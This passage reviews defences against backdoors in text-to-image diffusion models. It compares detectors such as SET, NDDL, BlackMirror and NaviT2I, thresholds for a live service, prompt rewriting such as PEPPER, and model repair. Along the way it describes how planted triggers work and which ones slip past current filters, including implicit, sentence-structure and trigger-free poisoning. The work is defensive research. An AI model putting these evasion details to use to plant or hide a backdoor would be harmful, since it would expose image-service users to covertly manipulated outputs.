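Testing words in pairs limits what the method can detect. BadT2I's patch backdoor adds a patch to the image but still shows a dog when the prompt asks for one, so no object word has to change its meaning. Xu and colleagues did not test this backdoor. A trigger that is a whole sentence, such as "I like this photo.", or a grammatical structure can't work in a two-word phrase.

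### Turning the attention scores up and down

SET is aimed at triggers like these. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li and colleagues argue that stealthy attacks suppress the traces that a detector can see in an ordinary generation, so the detector should disturb the network and watch its reaction. SET multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V,\qquad S=\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

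Suppose a position in the image has scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens. Normally the first token gets 73% of the weight. With $\lambda=0.2$ it gets 55%, and with $\lambda=20$ it gets practically all of it. A small factor spreads the weight almost equally over all the tokens, while a large one puts nearly all of it on the token with the highest score.

An example in the paper's appendix shows what the reaction depends on. If the two tokens have scores $a$ and $b$, weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output changes with $\lambda$ at the rate

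$$\left.\frac{dR^{\lambda}}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=1}=p_1p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2).$$

SET measures squared changes, so the square of this rate is what matters. The table puts invented numbers into the formula.

| Case | $a$, $b$ | $v_1-v_2$ | Rate | Rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary words | 2, 1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| A trigger with very different content | 2, 1 | 3 | 0.590 | 0.348 |
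| A trigger that takes nearly all the attention | 6, 0 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |

One trigger makes the layer react nine times as strongly as ordinary words do, while the other makes it react far less, because a token that already has 99.8% of the weight can gain little more. Li and colleagues accept that the direction of the change depends on the attack, and SET checks for any departure from normal.

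They also offer a theorem that, for $\lambda$ close to 1, the average squared change is about $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, where $\Gamma$ is one constant for clean prompts and another for triggered ones. If the constants differ, so do the average reactions. But the theorem assumes that clean and triggered prompts respond differently, which is most of what a defender would want to know. They state this condition in the appendix. The theorem also concerns only averages, which can differ even when the reactions to most individual prompts overlap. It applies to factors close to 1, while SET uses 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.

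To check a prompt, SET runs the first five denoising steps normally, then repeats them once for each of five factors. It records the squared changes in the cross-attention layers that work on a 16 × 16 grid. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has five of these layers outside its middle block, so each prompt gives 125 numbers, one for each combination of factor, step and layer.

A small neural network $g$ condenses these numbers into a point. Li and colleagues train it on clean prompts only, so that most of their points fall inside a ball with centre $c$ and radius $R$:

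$$\min_{g,R}\;R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\lVert g(f_i)-c\rVert^2-R^2\right).$$

Here $f_i$ holds the standardised numbers for clean prompt $i$, and $\nu$ controls how many of the $N$ prompts may fall outside the ball. The first term shrinks the ball, and the second penalises points outside it. SET flags a new prompt if its point lies outside the ball.

The table compares SET with DAA-S. Each cell gives AUROC and then accuracy, in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the AUROC that Wang and colleagues themselves measured for DAA-S.

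| Backdoor | SET | DAA-S, SET group's tests | DAA-S, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6 / 97.9 | 96.0 / 94.3 | 99.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6 / 96.9 | 82.0 / 85.5 | 99.5 |
| BadT2I | 99.9 / 99.3 | 97.3 / 98.0 | 61.3 |
| EvilEdit | 83.4 / 65.1 | 76.6 / 65.0 | 80.2 |
| IBA | 92.9 / 64.9 | 78.3 / 48.6 | 97.5 |
| Average | 95.1 / 84.8 | 86.0 / 78.3 | 87.7 |

SET's AUROC of 92.9% on IBA is its most impressive result, but its accuracy there was only 64.9%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, that accuracy means the false alarm rate and the share of missed triggers add up to 70.2%. The AUROC limits their product to at most 7.1%, so one of the two must be at least 58%. It is almost certainly the share of missed triggers, since Li and colleagues fitted the ball to clean prompts and it worked well on three other attacks. SET usually ranks IBA's triggered prompts as more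 suspicious than clean ones, but most of them still fall inside the ball.

DAA-S has similar averages, but its results on individual attacks differ widely. Its AUROC in the SET group's tests was 36 points higher on BadT2I and 19 points lower on IBA.

T2IShield's results on IBA differ even more. The SET group measured scores below 50% for both of T2IShield's tests, while Wang and colleagues measured 94.1% for the Frobenius test and 81.5% for the covariance test. The clean prompts may explain some of this difference, because Wang and colleagues made theirs by removing the trigger from the triggered prompts, so both sets described the same scenes. It now looks doubtful that IBA itself reverses the covariance test's ranking. T2IShield still failed in practice, because the Frobenius test had an F1 score of only 0.7% at its usual threshold.

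### How fragile SET is

Li and colleagues tested 18 variants of SET, each with one setting changed. The best had an average AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 95.1% for the default, and ten were below 50%.

The number of clean prompts is the most worrying of these settings. Adding 200 ordinary captions to 1,000 should barely change a sound estimate of what is normal, yet it lowered the AUROC to 44.5%, which is worse than chance. With 1,500 prompts, the AUROC was back up at 70.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that extra prompts add variety and enlarge the clean region. That could explain a drop in accuracy but not in AUROC, which depends only on the distance from the centre and not on the radius, so the network must have learned to arrange the prompts differently. Training it several times with different random starting points would show how much of this variation is random.

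The theorem is only about cross-attention, but SET also scales the scores in the self-attention layers, where positions in the image exchange information with each other. The theorem can't account for this addition, yet the detector's success seems to depend on it. Without it, the AUROC was 33.8%.

A defender who has never seen a triggered prompt could not have found the one good combination of settings. The 95.1% is therefore stronger evidence that the information is present than that someone could extract it from an unfamiliar model.

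### Predicting the next step

NDDL, from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, learns how generation normally unfolds rather than what triggers look like. Its developers, a different Li and colleagues, didn't want to rely on one particular symptom of a backdoor, since a new attack may not produce it.

At each step, NDDL summarises three things: the attention weights in the first cross-attention layer, the latent, and the predicted noise. The summary $r_t$ includes how concentrated the attention is, for example, and how much the latent has changed since the last step. A neural network trained on clean generations takes $r_t$ and the step number and predicts the next summary, $\hat r_{t+1}$. The error is

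$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the summary. NDDL divides the steps into short windows $W_i$, averages the error in each and takes the worst window as the prompt's score:

$$S=\max_i\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{t\in W_i}E_t.$$

If three windows have average errors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6. Averaging all three would give 0.33 and partly hide the high error in the middle window.

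The paper supports this with a bound. If the network's error on normal steps is at most $\eta$ and the backdoor shifts a step by $\delta$, a clean error is at most $\eta$ and a triggered one is at least $\lVert\delta\rVert-\eta$. These ranges are guaranteed not to overlap only if $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is more than $2\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.2, a shift of size 0.5 is guaranteed to be detectable, but one of 0.3 might not be. As with SET, the mathematics doesn't show whether real backdoors cause large enough shifts.

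The most interesting result is what happened when the group removed some of the signals. They tested each combination on BadT2I.

| Signals | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Latent | 59.5 |
| Attention | 62.3 |
| Noise | 62.9 |
| Latent and noise | 70.9 |
| Attention and noise | 86.9 |
| Attention and latent | 88.8 |
| All three | 99.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the signals complement each other, but this understates the effect. If the three single scores were independent and followed bell curves, the best way of adding them up would reach only about 70%, so NDDL must be using relations between the signals to reach 99.2%. The network may learn, for example, which changes in the latent normally follow a certain pattern of attention. A trigger could then break that relation even if each signal looked ordinary on its own. Repeating the experiment on a second backdoor would help show whether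 this holds beyond BadT2I.

NDDL averaged 98.2% over five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.0% on Stable Diffusion XL. Its AUROC was 92.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the denoiser is a transformer. These are the highest figures for any detector here, but no other group has tested it, and the five attacks didn't include IBA or any other implicit trigger.

Locating the trigger in a flagged prompt takes a lot of computation because NDDL tries several substitutes for every word. A ten-word prompt with nine substitutes per word requires 90 partial generations.

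The strongest competitor in those tests was STEDF, which Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *STEDiff* together with the STEBA attack. They found that backdoor attacks are redundant in space and time, meaning attackers change more of the model, at more of the steps, than they need to. STEBA exploits this redundancy to plant a backdoor more efficiently. According to Li and colleagues, STEDF looks for the resulting patterns in the weights and across the steps. In their tests it averaged 96.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and beat NDDL on BadT2I. Its weakest result was on STEBA, with 89.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 83.1% on XL, presumably because an attack without the redundant changes leaves less for STEDF to find.

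*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) also follows the course of a generation, by checking whether the noise predictions stay consistent over time.

### Comparing the picture with the prompt

All of these detectors need access to the model's internals. BlackMirror, like UFID, needs only the prompt and the generated pictures. UFID relies on a triggered prompt producing similar pictures each time, whereas Li and colleagues, the third group of that name, assume that one element of the picture contradicts the prompt and recurs.

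In the prompt "A cute dog jumps up to catch a frisbee", the phrase "cute dog" could be a trigger for a cat. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, a dog and a frisbee. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, is run on the image several times to list the objects it identifies at least half of the time. If these are a cat, a frisbee and a tree, the frisbee matches the prompt, the cat and the tree are new, and the dog is missing.

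The tree is harmless, so BlackMirror has to distinguish it from the cat. It removes matching objects such as the frisbee from the prompt, generates five more pictures and checks each one for a cat, a tree and a dog. The trigger is still in the prompt, so the cat should appear in all five pictures, while the tree will probably appear in only some of them.

Without this second stage, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts, because image models often add things or leave them out. With it, the average false alarm rate over eight backdoors was 15.1%. BlackMirror caught 95.4% of triggered prompts and had an F1 score of 89.5%, compared with 72.3% for UFID. The group measured an F1 score of 87.1% for NaviT2I, which caught fewer triggers but also raised fewer false alarms.

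The text of the BlackMirror paper reports a false alarm rate below 5% for backdoors that replace an object, but the paper's table lists 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit.

BlackMirror flags a prompt only if the average probability of a "yes" over the five pictures exceeds 0.999 (or of a "no", for a missing object). A single picture at 0.99 is therefore enough to clear the prompt, even if the other four are at 1. Such a strict threshold works for a target that the vision-language model identifies with near certainty. It may be one reason why BlackMirror caught only 52% of triggered prompts when BadT2I turned a motorbike into a bicycle, a pair that is easier to confuse than a dog and a cat.

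BlackMirror requires no training and no clean prompts, but the defender has to know which kinds of target to look for, because it runs separate checks for objects, patches and styles. A backdoor that slightly changed people's facial expressions might escape all three. Removing objects could also destroy a trigger that consists of sentence structure, and Li and colleagues didn't test such a trigger.

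### What each detector needs

The times in the table come from different graphics cards, so the number of denoising steps is a better measure of how much computation each detector needs. SET's 25 extra steps would take roughly four seconds on the card that Zhai and colleagues used for NaviT2I, and BlackMirror's five extra pictures would take about 37 seconds, not counting the time spent querying the vision-language model.

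| Detector | Signal | Access | Data for setting it up | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | Change in activations when a token is masked | Activations and text encoder | Clean prompts for the threshold | About 7 steps, 1.24 s |
| DAA | Speed at which attention to the end marker changes | Attention maps | Clean and triggered prompts | 5–6 steps of the normal generation, 0.32–0.41 s |
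| GrainPS | Shift in an object word's keys and values | Text encoder and cross-attention weights | 1,000 clean prompts, though 10 gave a similar threshold | No denoising steps, but 11.8 s as measured |
| SET | Reaction to scaled attention scores | Attention layers, which it must also alter | 1,000 clean prompts, and very sensitive to the number | 25 extra steps |
| NDDL | Error in predicting the next step | Attention, latent and predicted noise | Clean prompts to train the predictor | No extra steps, but works best around steps 16–30 |
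| BlackMirror | Lasting mismatch between prompt and picture | Prompts and pictures only | None, but needs a list of target types | 5 extra pictures and about 3 further checks |

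## Using a prompt filter on a running image service

In most of the tests above, half the prompts contained a trigger. On a public image service, nearly every prompt would be clean, so a filter's mistakes on clean prompts would matter much more than in those tests.

### How many alarms would be false

Zhai and colleagues set the filter's threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If those scores were normally distributed, the filter would flag 11.5% of clean prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger and the filter never missed one, it would raise about 115 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

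The table repeats this calculation for other shares of triggered prompts.

| Triggered prompts | False alarms per real catch | Flagged prompts that contain a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 115 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,150 | 0.09% |

These figures are calculated from the published threshold. *BlackMirror* measured a false alarm rate of 9.3% and a detection rate of 84.8%, which give a similar result of 110 false alarms per trigger caught if one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger.

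The defender sets the threshold from clean prompts, so NaviT2I should flag roughly the same share of them whether or not the model has a backdoor. An operator who gets hundreds of alarms on the first day therefore can't tell from that number whether the model is safe.

### Moving the threshold

Zhai and colleagues tried four values of the multiplier $m$, the number of standard deviations in the threshold. The table gives their accuracies in per cent, next to the false alarm rate that a normal distribution would produce.

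| $m$ | False alarms if scores were normal | Rickrolling, whole prompt | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | Average of eight backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13.6 | 89.8 | 80.4 | 73.0 | 89.2 |
| 1.2 | 11.5 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 89.3 |
| 1.3 | 9.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 70.6 | 88.9 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 93.5 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 88.3 |

(The paper prints the last average as 77.03. That figure leaves out the result for BadT2I's one-token trigger, which appears with a typing error as "90..4". The eight values average 88.3.)

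Accuracy in the Rickrolling column rises as the threshold gets stricter, which supports the earlier conclusion that nearly all of the errors there are false alarms. As the threshold rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the sum of the false alarm rate and the share of missed triggers falls by 4.6 points, close to the 4.8-point drop in false alarms alone expected under a normal distribution.

Detection accuracy on EvilEdit instead falls from 71.7% to 66.8%, so the two error rates together rise from 56.6% to 66.4%. Raising the threshold can't add false alarms, so the whole increase comes from missed triggers. If clean scores were normally distributed, the filter would catch about 55% of EvilEdit's triggers at a threshold of 1.2 and 40% at 1.5.

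Zhai and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.2 because it gave the best average accuracy. That is reasonable for their test but a poor guide for a service. Half of their test prompts contained triggers, so accuracy treats missing 1% of triggers as exactly as bad as flagging 1% of clean prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, this makes one miss as bad as 999 false alarms. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.5 on EvilEdit would avoid about 48 false alarms per 1,000 prompts and miss one more trigger in roughly every 6,800 prompts. An operator would have to consider a miss about 330 times as bad as a false alarm to prefer the lower threshold. That might be right if the backdoor's target is illegal material, but it is hard to justify if the target is something harmless, such as a zebra.

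To get down to one false alarm per trigger, the service would need a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which means a multiplier of about 3.1 under a normal distribution. Nobody has published results for a threshold that strict. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that triggered scores follow a normal distribution as wide as that of the clean scores, shifted far enough to give the published AUROC. For BadT2I's one-token trigger, this method gives accuracies of 90.6% and 90.5% at multipliers of 1.2 and 1.5, compared with measured values of 91.4% and 90.4%. At 3.1, it predicts that the filter would catch a third of those triggers. The estimate for EvilEdit is about one in twenty, which is probably too high, because the method overestimates the filter's accuracy on EvilEdit at both lower multipliers.

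Setting such a threshold would also take far more data. Only one in 1,000 clean prompts should score above it, so with a sample of that size the threshold would depend on a few unusual prompts. A service has plenty of its users' prompts to draw on, and they suit this purpose better than photo captions because they resemble the prompts the filter will check. A few triggered prompts among them would do little harm.

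### Refusing the prompt

Refusing to generate an image is the simplest response to a flagged prompt, and the only one that reliably keeps the backdoor's target from appearing when the flag is correct. It is also the response that makes false alarms most annoying. If each clean prompt has an 11.5% chance of a false alarm, someone who enters 20 different clean prompts has a 91% chance of at least one refusal. The user would have no idea why a harmless prompt, such as one about a boy in the ocean, was refused.

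An operator could pool the flagged prompts to help identify the trigger. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 might contain a trigger and about 11,500 would be false alarms. If the trigger is "mignneko", that word would have the highest value in many flagged prompts, while the false alarms would be spread over thousands of ordinary words. "Beautiful cat" would be harder to spot, but the filter should still flag prompts with that phrase several times as often as others. The operator could then generate a few pictures with and without the suspected phrase and check whether a zebra appears. Once the operator knows the trigger, a plain text search can find it in every later prompt.

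This use seems more promising than blocking prompts one at a time, because an occasional miss hardly matters and false alarms don't deny any user a picture. But it won't protect the first victims or help against a trigger that is used only once. Zhai and colleagues evaluate each prompt separately, so how well pooling works is unknown.

### Masking the suspected word

The service could generate the image without the suspicious token instead of refusing the request. NaviT2I has already run the first denoising step on the prompt with that token masked, so the service could continue from that step.

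For this to work, the filter has to identify the right token. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, Li and colleagues found that NaviT2I recovered the full trigger in 96.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 81.5% of those with a sentence trigger. The second figure may understate how often masking would disable the backdoor. If the backdoor needs the whole sentence, masking one of its words, such as "photo", would disable it even if the filter missed another, such as "like". However, Li and colleagues measured only whether the detector found the tokens and did not generate images from the masked prompts.

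Masking works best when the trigger adds nothing the user wanted. Removing a zero-width space restores the original prompt exactly, and removing "beautiful" from "beautiful cat" still leaves a cat. If the trigger is a look-alike letter in "boat", masking could also remove part of the word's meaning, so it would be better to replace the letter with the Latin one it resembles.

A false alarm does less harm when the service ignores the suspect word than when it refuses the prompt, but it can still spoil the picture. The token with the highest value in a clean prompt is often an important one. In the invented example about the boy in the ocean, it was "boy", so the user would get an ocean with nobody in it. A service could show the picture with a note saying which word it had ignored and let the user restore it, but anyone who knows the trigger could then restore that too.

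### Rewriting every prompt

Rewriting avoids the problem of the threshold altogether, because it treats every prompt as if it might contain a trigger.

*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this with small random changes. It first maps look-alike characters to ordinary Latin letters. It then replaces some words with synonyms or translations, so "white cat" may become "white gato". Finally, it deletes, swaps or inserts a few characters, which turns "beautiful car" into "beautful car". That misspelling alone makes the model generate a car instead of the backdoor's chow chow.

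*PEPPER*, from November 2025, is by the same four researchers and a fifth. They had noticed that a backdoor often affects phrases close in meaning to the trigger. For example, "pretty neko" produced a zebra, just as "beautiful cat" did. PEPPER therefore uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite the prompt as a description that is far from the original in meaning but would look much the same in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". The idea comes from a jailbreak that gets past a filter by asking for watermelon juice instead of blood. The language model also adds unobtrusive details, because several backdoors work less well in long prompts.

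The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that still produced the target. Both papers used CLIP to judge the pictures, but their prompts and some of their targets differed, so the last two columns are only loosely comparable.

| Backdoor | Trigger | No defence, 2024 test | Random changes, 2024 test | PEPPER, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Oriya letter resembling "O" | 100 | 0 | 0 |
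| Personalisation | "beautiful car" | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100 | 30 | – |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99 | 28 | 81 |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | – | – | 3 |

Both methods defeat backdoors in the text encoder and in learned tokens, but both have trouble with VillanDiffusion. PEPPER fails on "latte coffee". Replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave 74%, so the choice of language model is not the main problem. The backdoor may cover such a wide range of drinks that a beige beverage still triggers it.

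The 3% result for EvilEdit is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. The 2025 test used long captions, and *PEPPER* reports that EvilEdit's success rate on those was already zero with no defence. A better test used another EvilEdit trigger, "mb pen", presumably in short prompts, since the backdoor worked there. Ordinary paraphrasing left the attack's success rate at 99% or more, and PEPPER cut it to 1% or less.

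The effect on image quality is harder to judge. Chew and colleagues found that their random changes to prompts lowered FID, for example from 41.36 to 31.25 with Rickrolling. A lower FID normally indicates better images, but FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, so a model that draws a good car when asked for a cat can still get a good FID. When the researchers tested the same method again for the "mb pen" comparison, FID was a poor 85.11, which they blamed on changes such as "cat" to "car" and "pen" to "pan".

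In that comparison PEPPER's FID was 37.95, against 11.19 for ordinary paraphrasing, so rewriting a prompt to be far enough from the trigger makes FID worse. On long captions PEPPER's FID was about 32 for most of the backdoors, compared with about 24 for T2IShield, which changes only the prompts it flags. *PEPPER* calls the difference slight, but it affects every user, and someone who has carefully worded a prompt may not want extra details in the picture.

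Rewriting can also add a trigger to a harmless prompt. If the trigger is a common word such as "kitty", a program that swaps in synonyms could put it into a prompt about a cat. PEPPER is designed to preserve how the scene looks, so it would probably also preserve a trigger that consists of the scene itself. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* notes that rewriting tends to work less well as triggers become more natural and more closely tied to the ordinary meaning of the prompt. A thorough rewrite might well break up a trigger based on sentence structure, which NaviT2I can't detect, but neither rewriting paper tested this.

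Rewriting prompts before a detector checks them can weaken the defence. *PEPPER* reports that adding its rewriter consistently improves existing defences, but its own table has exceptions. For example, UFID alone reduced the attack success rate for "latte coffee" to 0%, but with PEPPER in front the rate was 9%. A rewrite can weaken the signs a detector looks for without disabling the backdoor, which would explain this. It seems better to check the original prompt first and rewrite it only if the filter flags it. Most prompts would then run exactly as typed, and a false alarm would mean a slightly different picture instead of a refusal. The triggers that the filter misses would still get through, which for EvilEdit could be nearly half of them.

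### Repairing the model

All of these measures leave the backdoor in place. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, try to remove it by having the model teach itself. They give one copy of the backdoored model a clean prompt and another copy the same prompt with the trigger, then train the second to behave like the first. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}},$$

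where the two terms measure how much the copies differ in their predicted noise and in their cross-attention maps, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The clean prompt has no map for the trigger itself, so the researchers tried several substitutes, including random noise and an all-black map.

They report removing 100% of patch backdoors and 93% of style backdoors, measured as the share of 100 triggered prompts that gave clean pictures after the repair. The two figures come from different versions of the method. Substituting random noise removed 100% of patch backdoors and 85% of style backdoors, while substituting the black map removed 98% and 93%. Leaving out the attention term gave 97% and 90%, so with only 100 prompts it is unclear how much that term adds. An automatic measure of image quality did not get worse after the repair with either substitute.

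These are good results, but the method needs to know at least part of the trigger, which a filter can supply. An operator could use NaviT2I's flags to find a suspicious phrase, confirm it with a few pictures and then train the model to ignore it. The filter would then be less necessary. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025) takes a similar approach to repair.

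Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues change only the UNet, so their method doesn't fix a backdoored text encoder like Rickrolling's. If the model is supposed to use the standard CLIP encoder, the operator can replace the backdoored one with the public original, which may be simpler.

### Who can use the filter

Only someone who has a model's weights can run NaviT2I. This includes people who download a model and the developer of a closed one. Customers of a closed service can rewrite their prompts or use a detector that needs only images, but otherwise they have to rely on the provider.

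*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports more than 50,000 text-to-image models on Hugging Face and more than 3 million downloads a month of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. A filter makes the most sense for customised models, since it is easy to get a clean copy of an unmodified one.

### What no prompt filter can catch

A prompt filter can only find a trigger that is in the prompt. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoning training pictures so that a model adds a company's logo to its images without any trigger. Every prompt is equally affected, so no word stands out, and masking or rewriting the prompt has no effect. The same is true of a model trained to draw a certain group of people unfavourably whenever they appear.

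*BlackMirror* (Li et al.) mentions that some backdoors in diffusion models respond to a pattern in the starting noise instead of the prompt. A service that generates its own noise is fairly safe from these, but one that lets users upload a picture as a starting point needs to check the picture too.

### Evidence of real attacks

The papers on NaviT2I, its rivals and prompt rewriting test backdoors that researchers planted, and none documents a backdoored image generator in public use. The closest thing to a field test is another experiment, by Chen, He and colleagues (2026). *Customization under Fire* reports that their own poisoned add-ons went undetected on two model-sharing sites, Civitai and Liblib, which check images and text but not weights.

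This is weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because a successfully backdoored model would look normal to almost everyone who used it, and a user who got one strange picture would probably just try again. But it means that the figure of one triggered prompt in 1,000 is an assumption. The true rate may well be zero on most services, in which case every alarm would be false.
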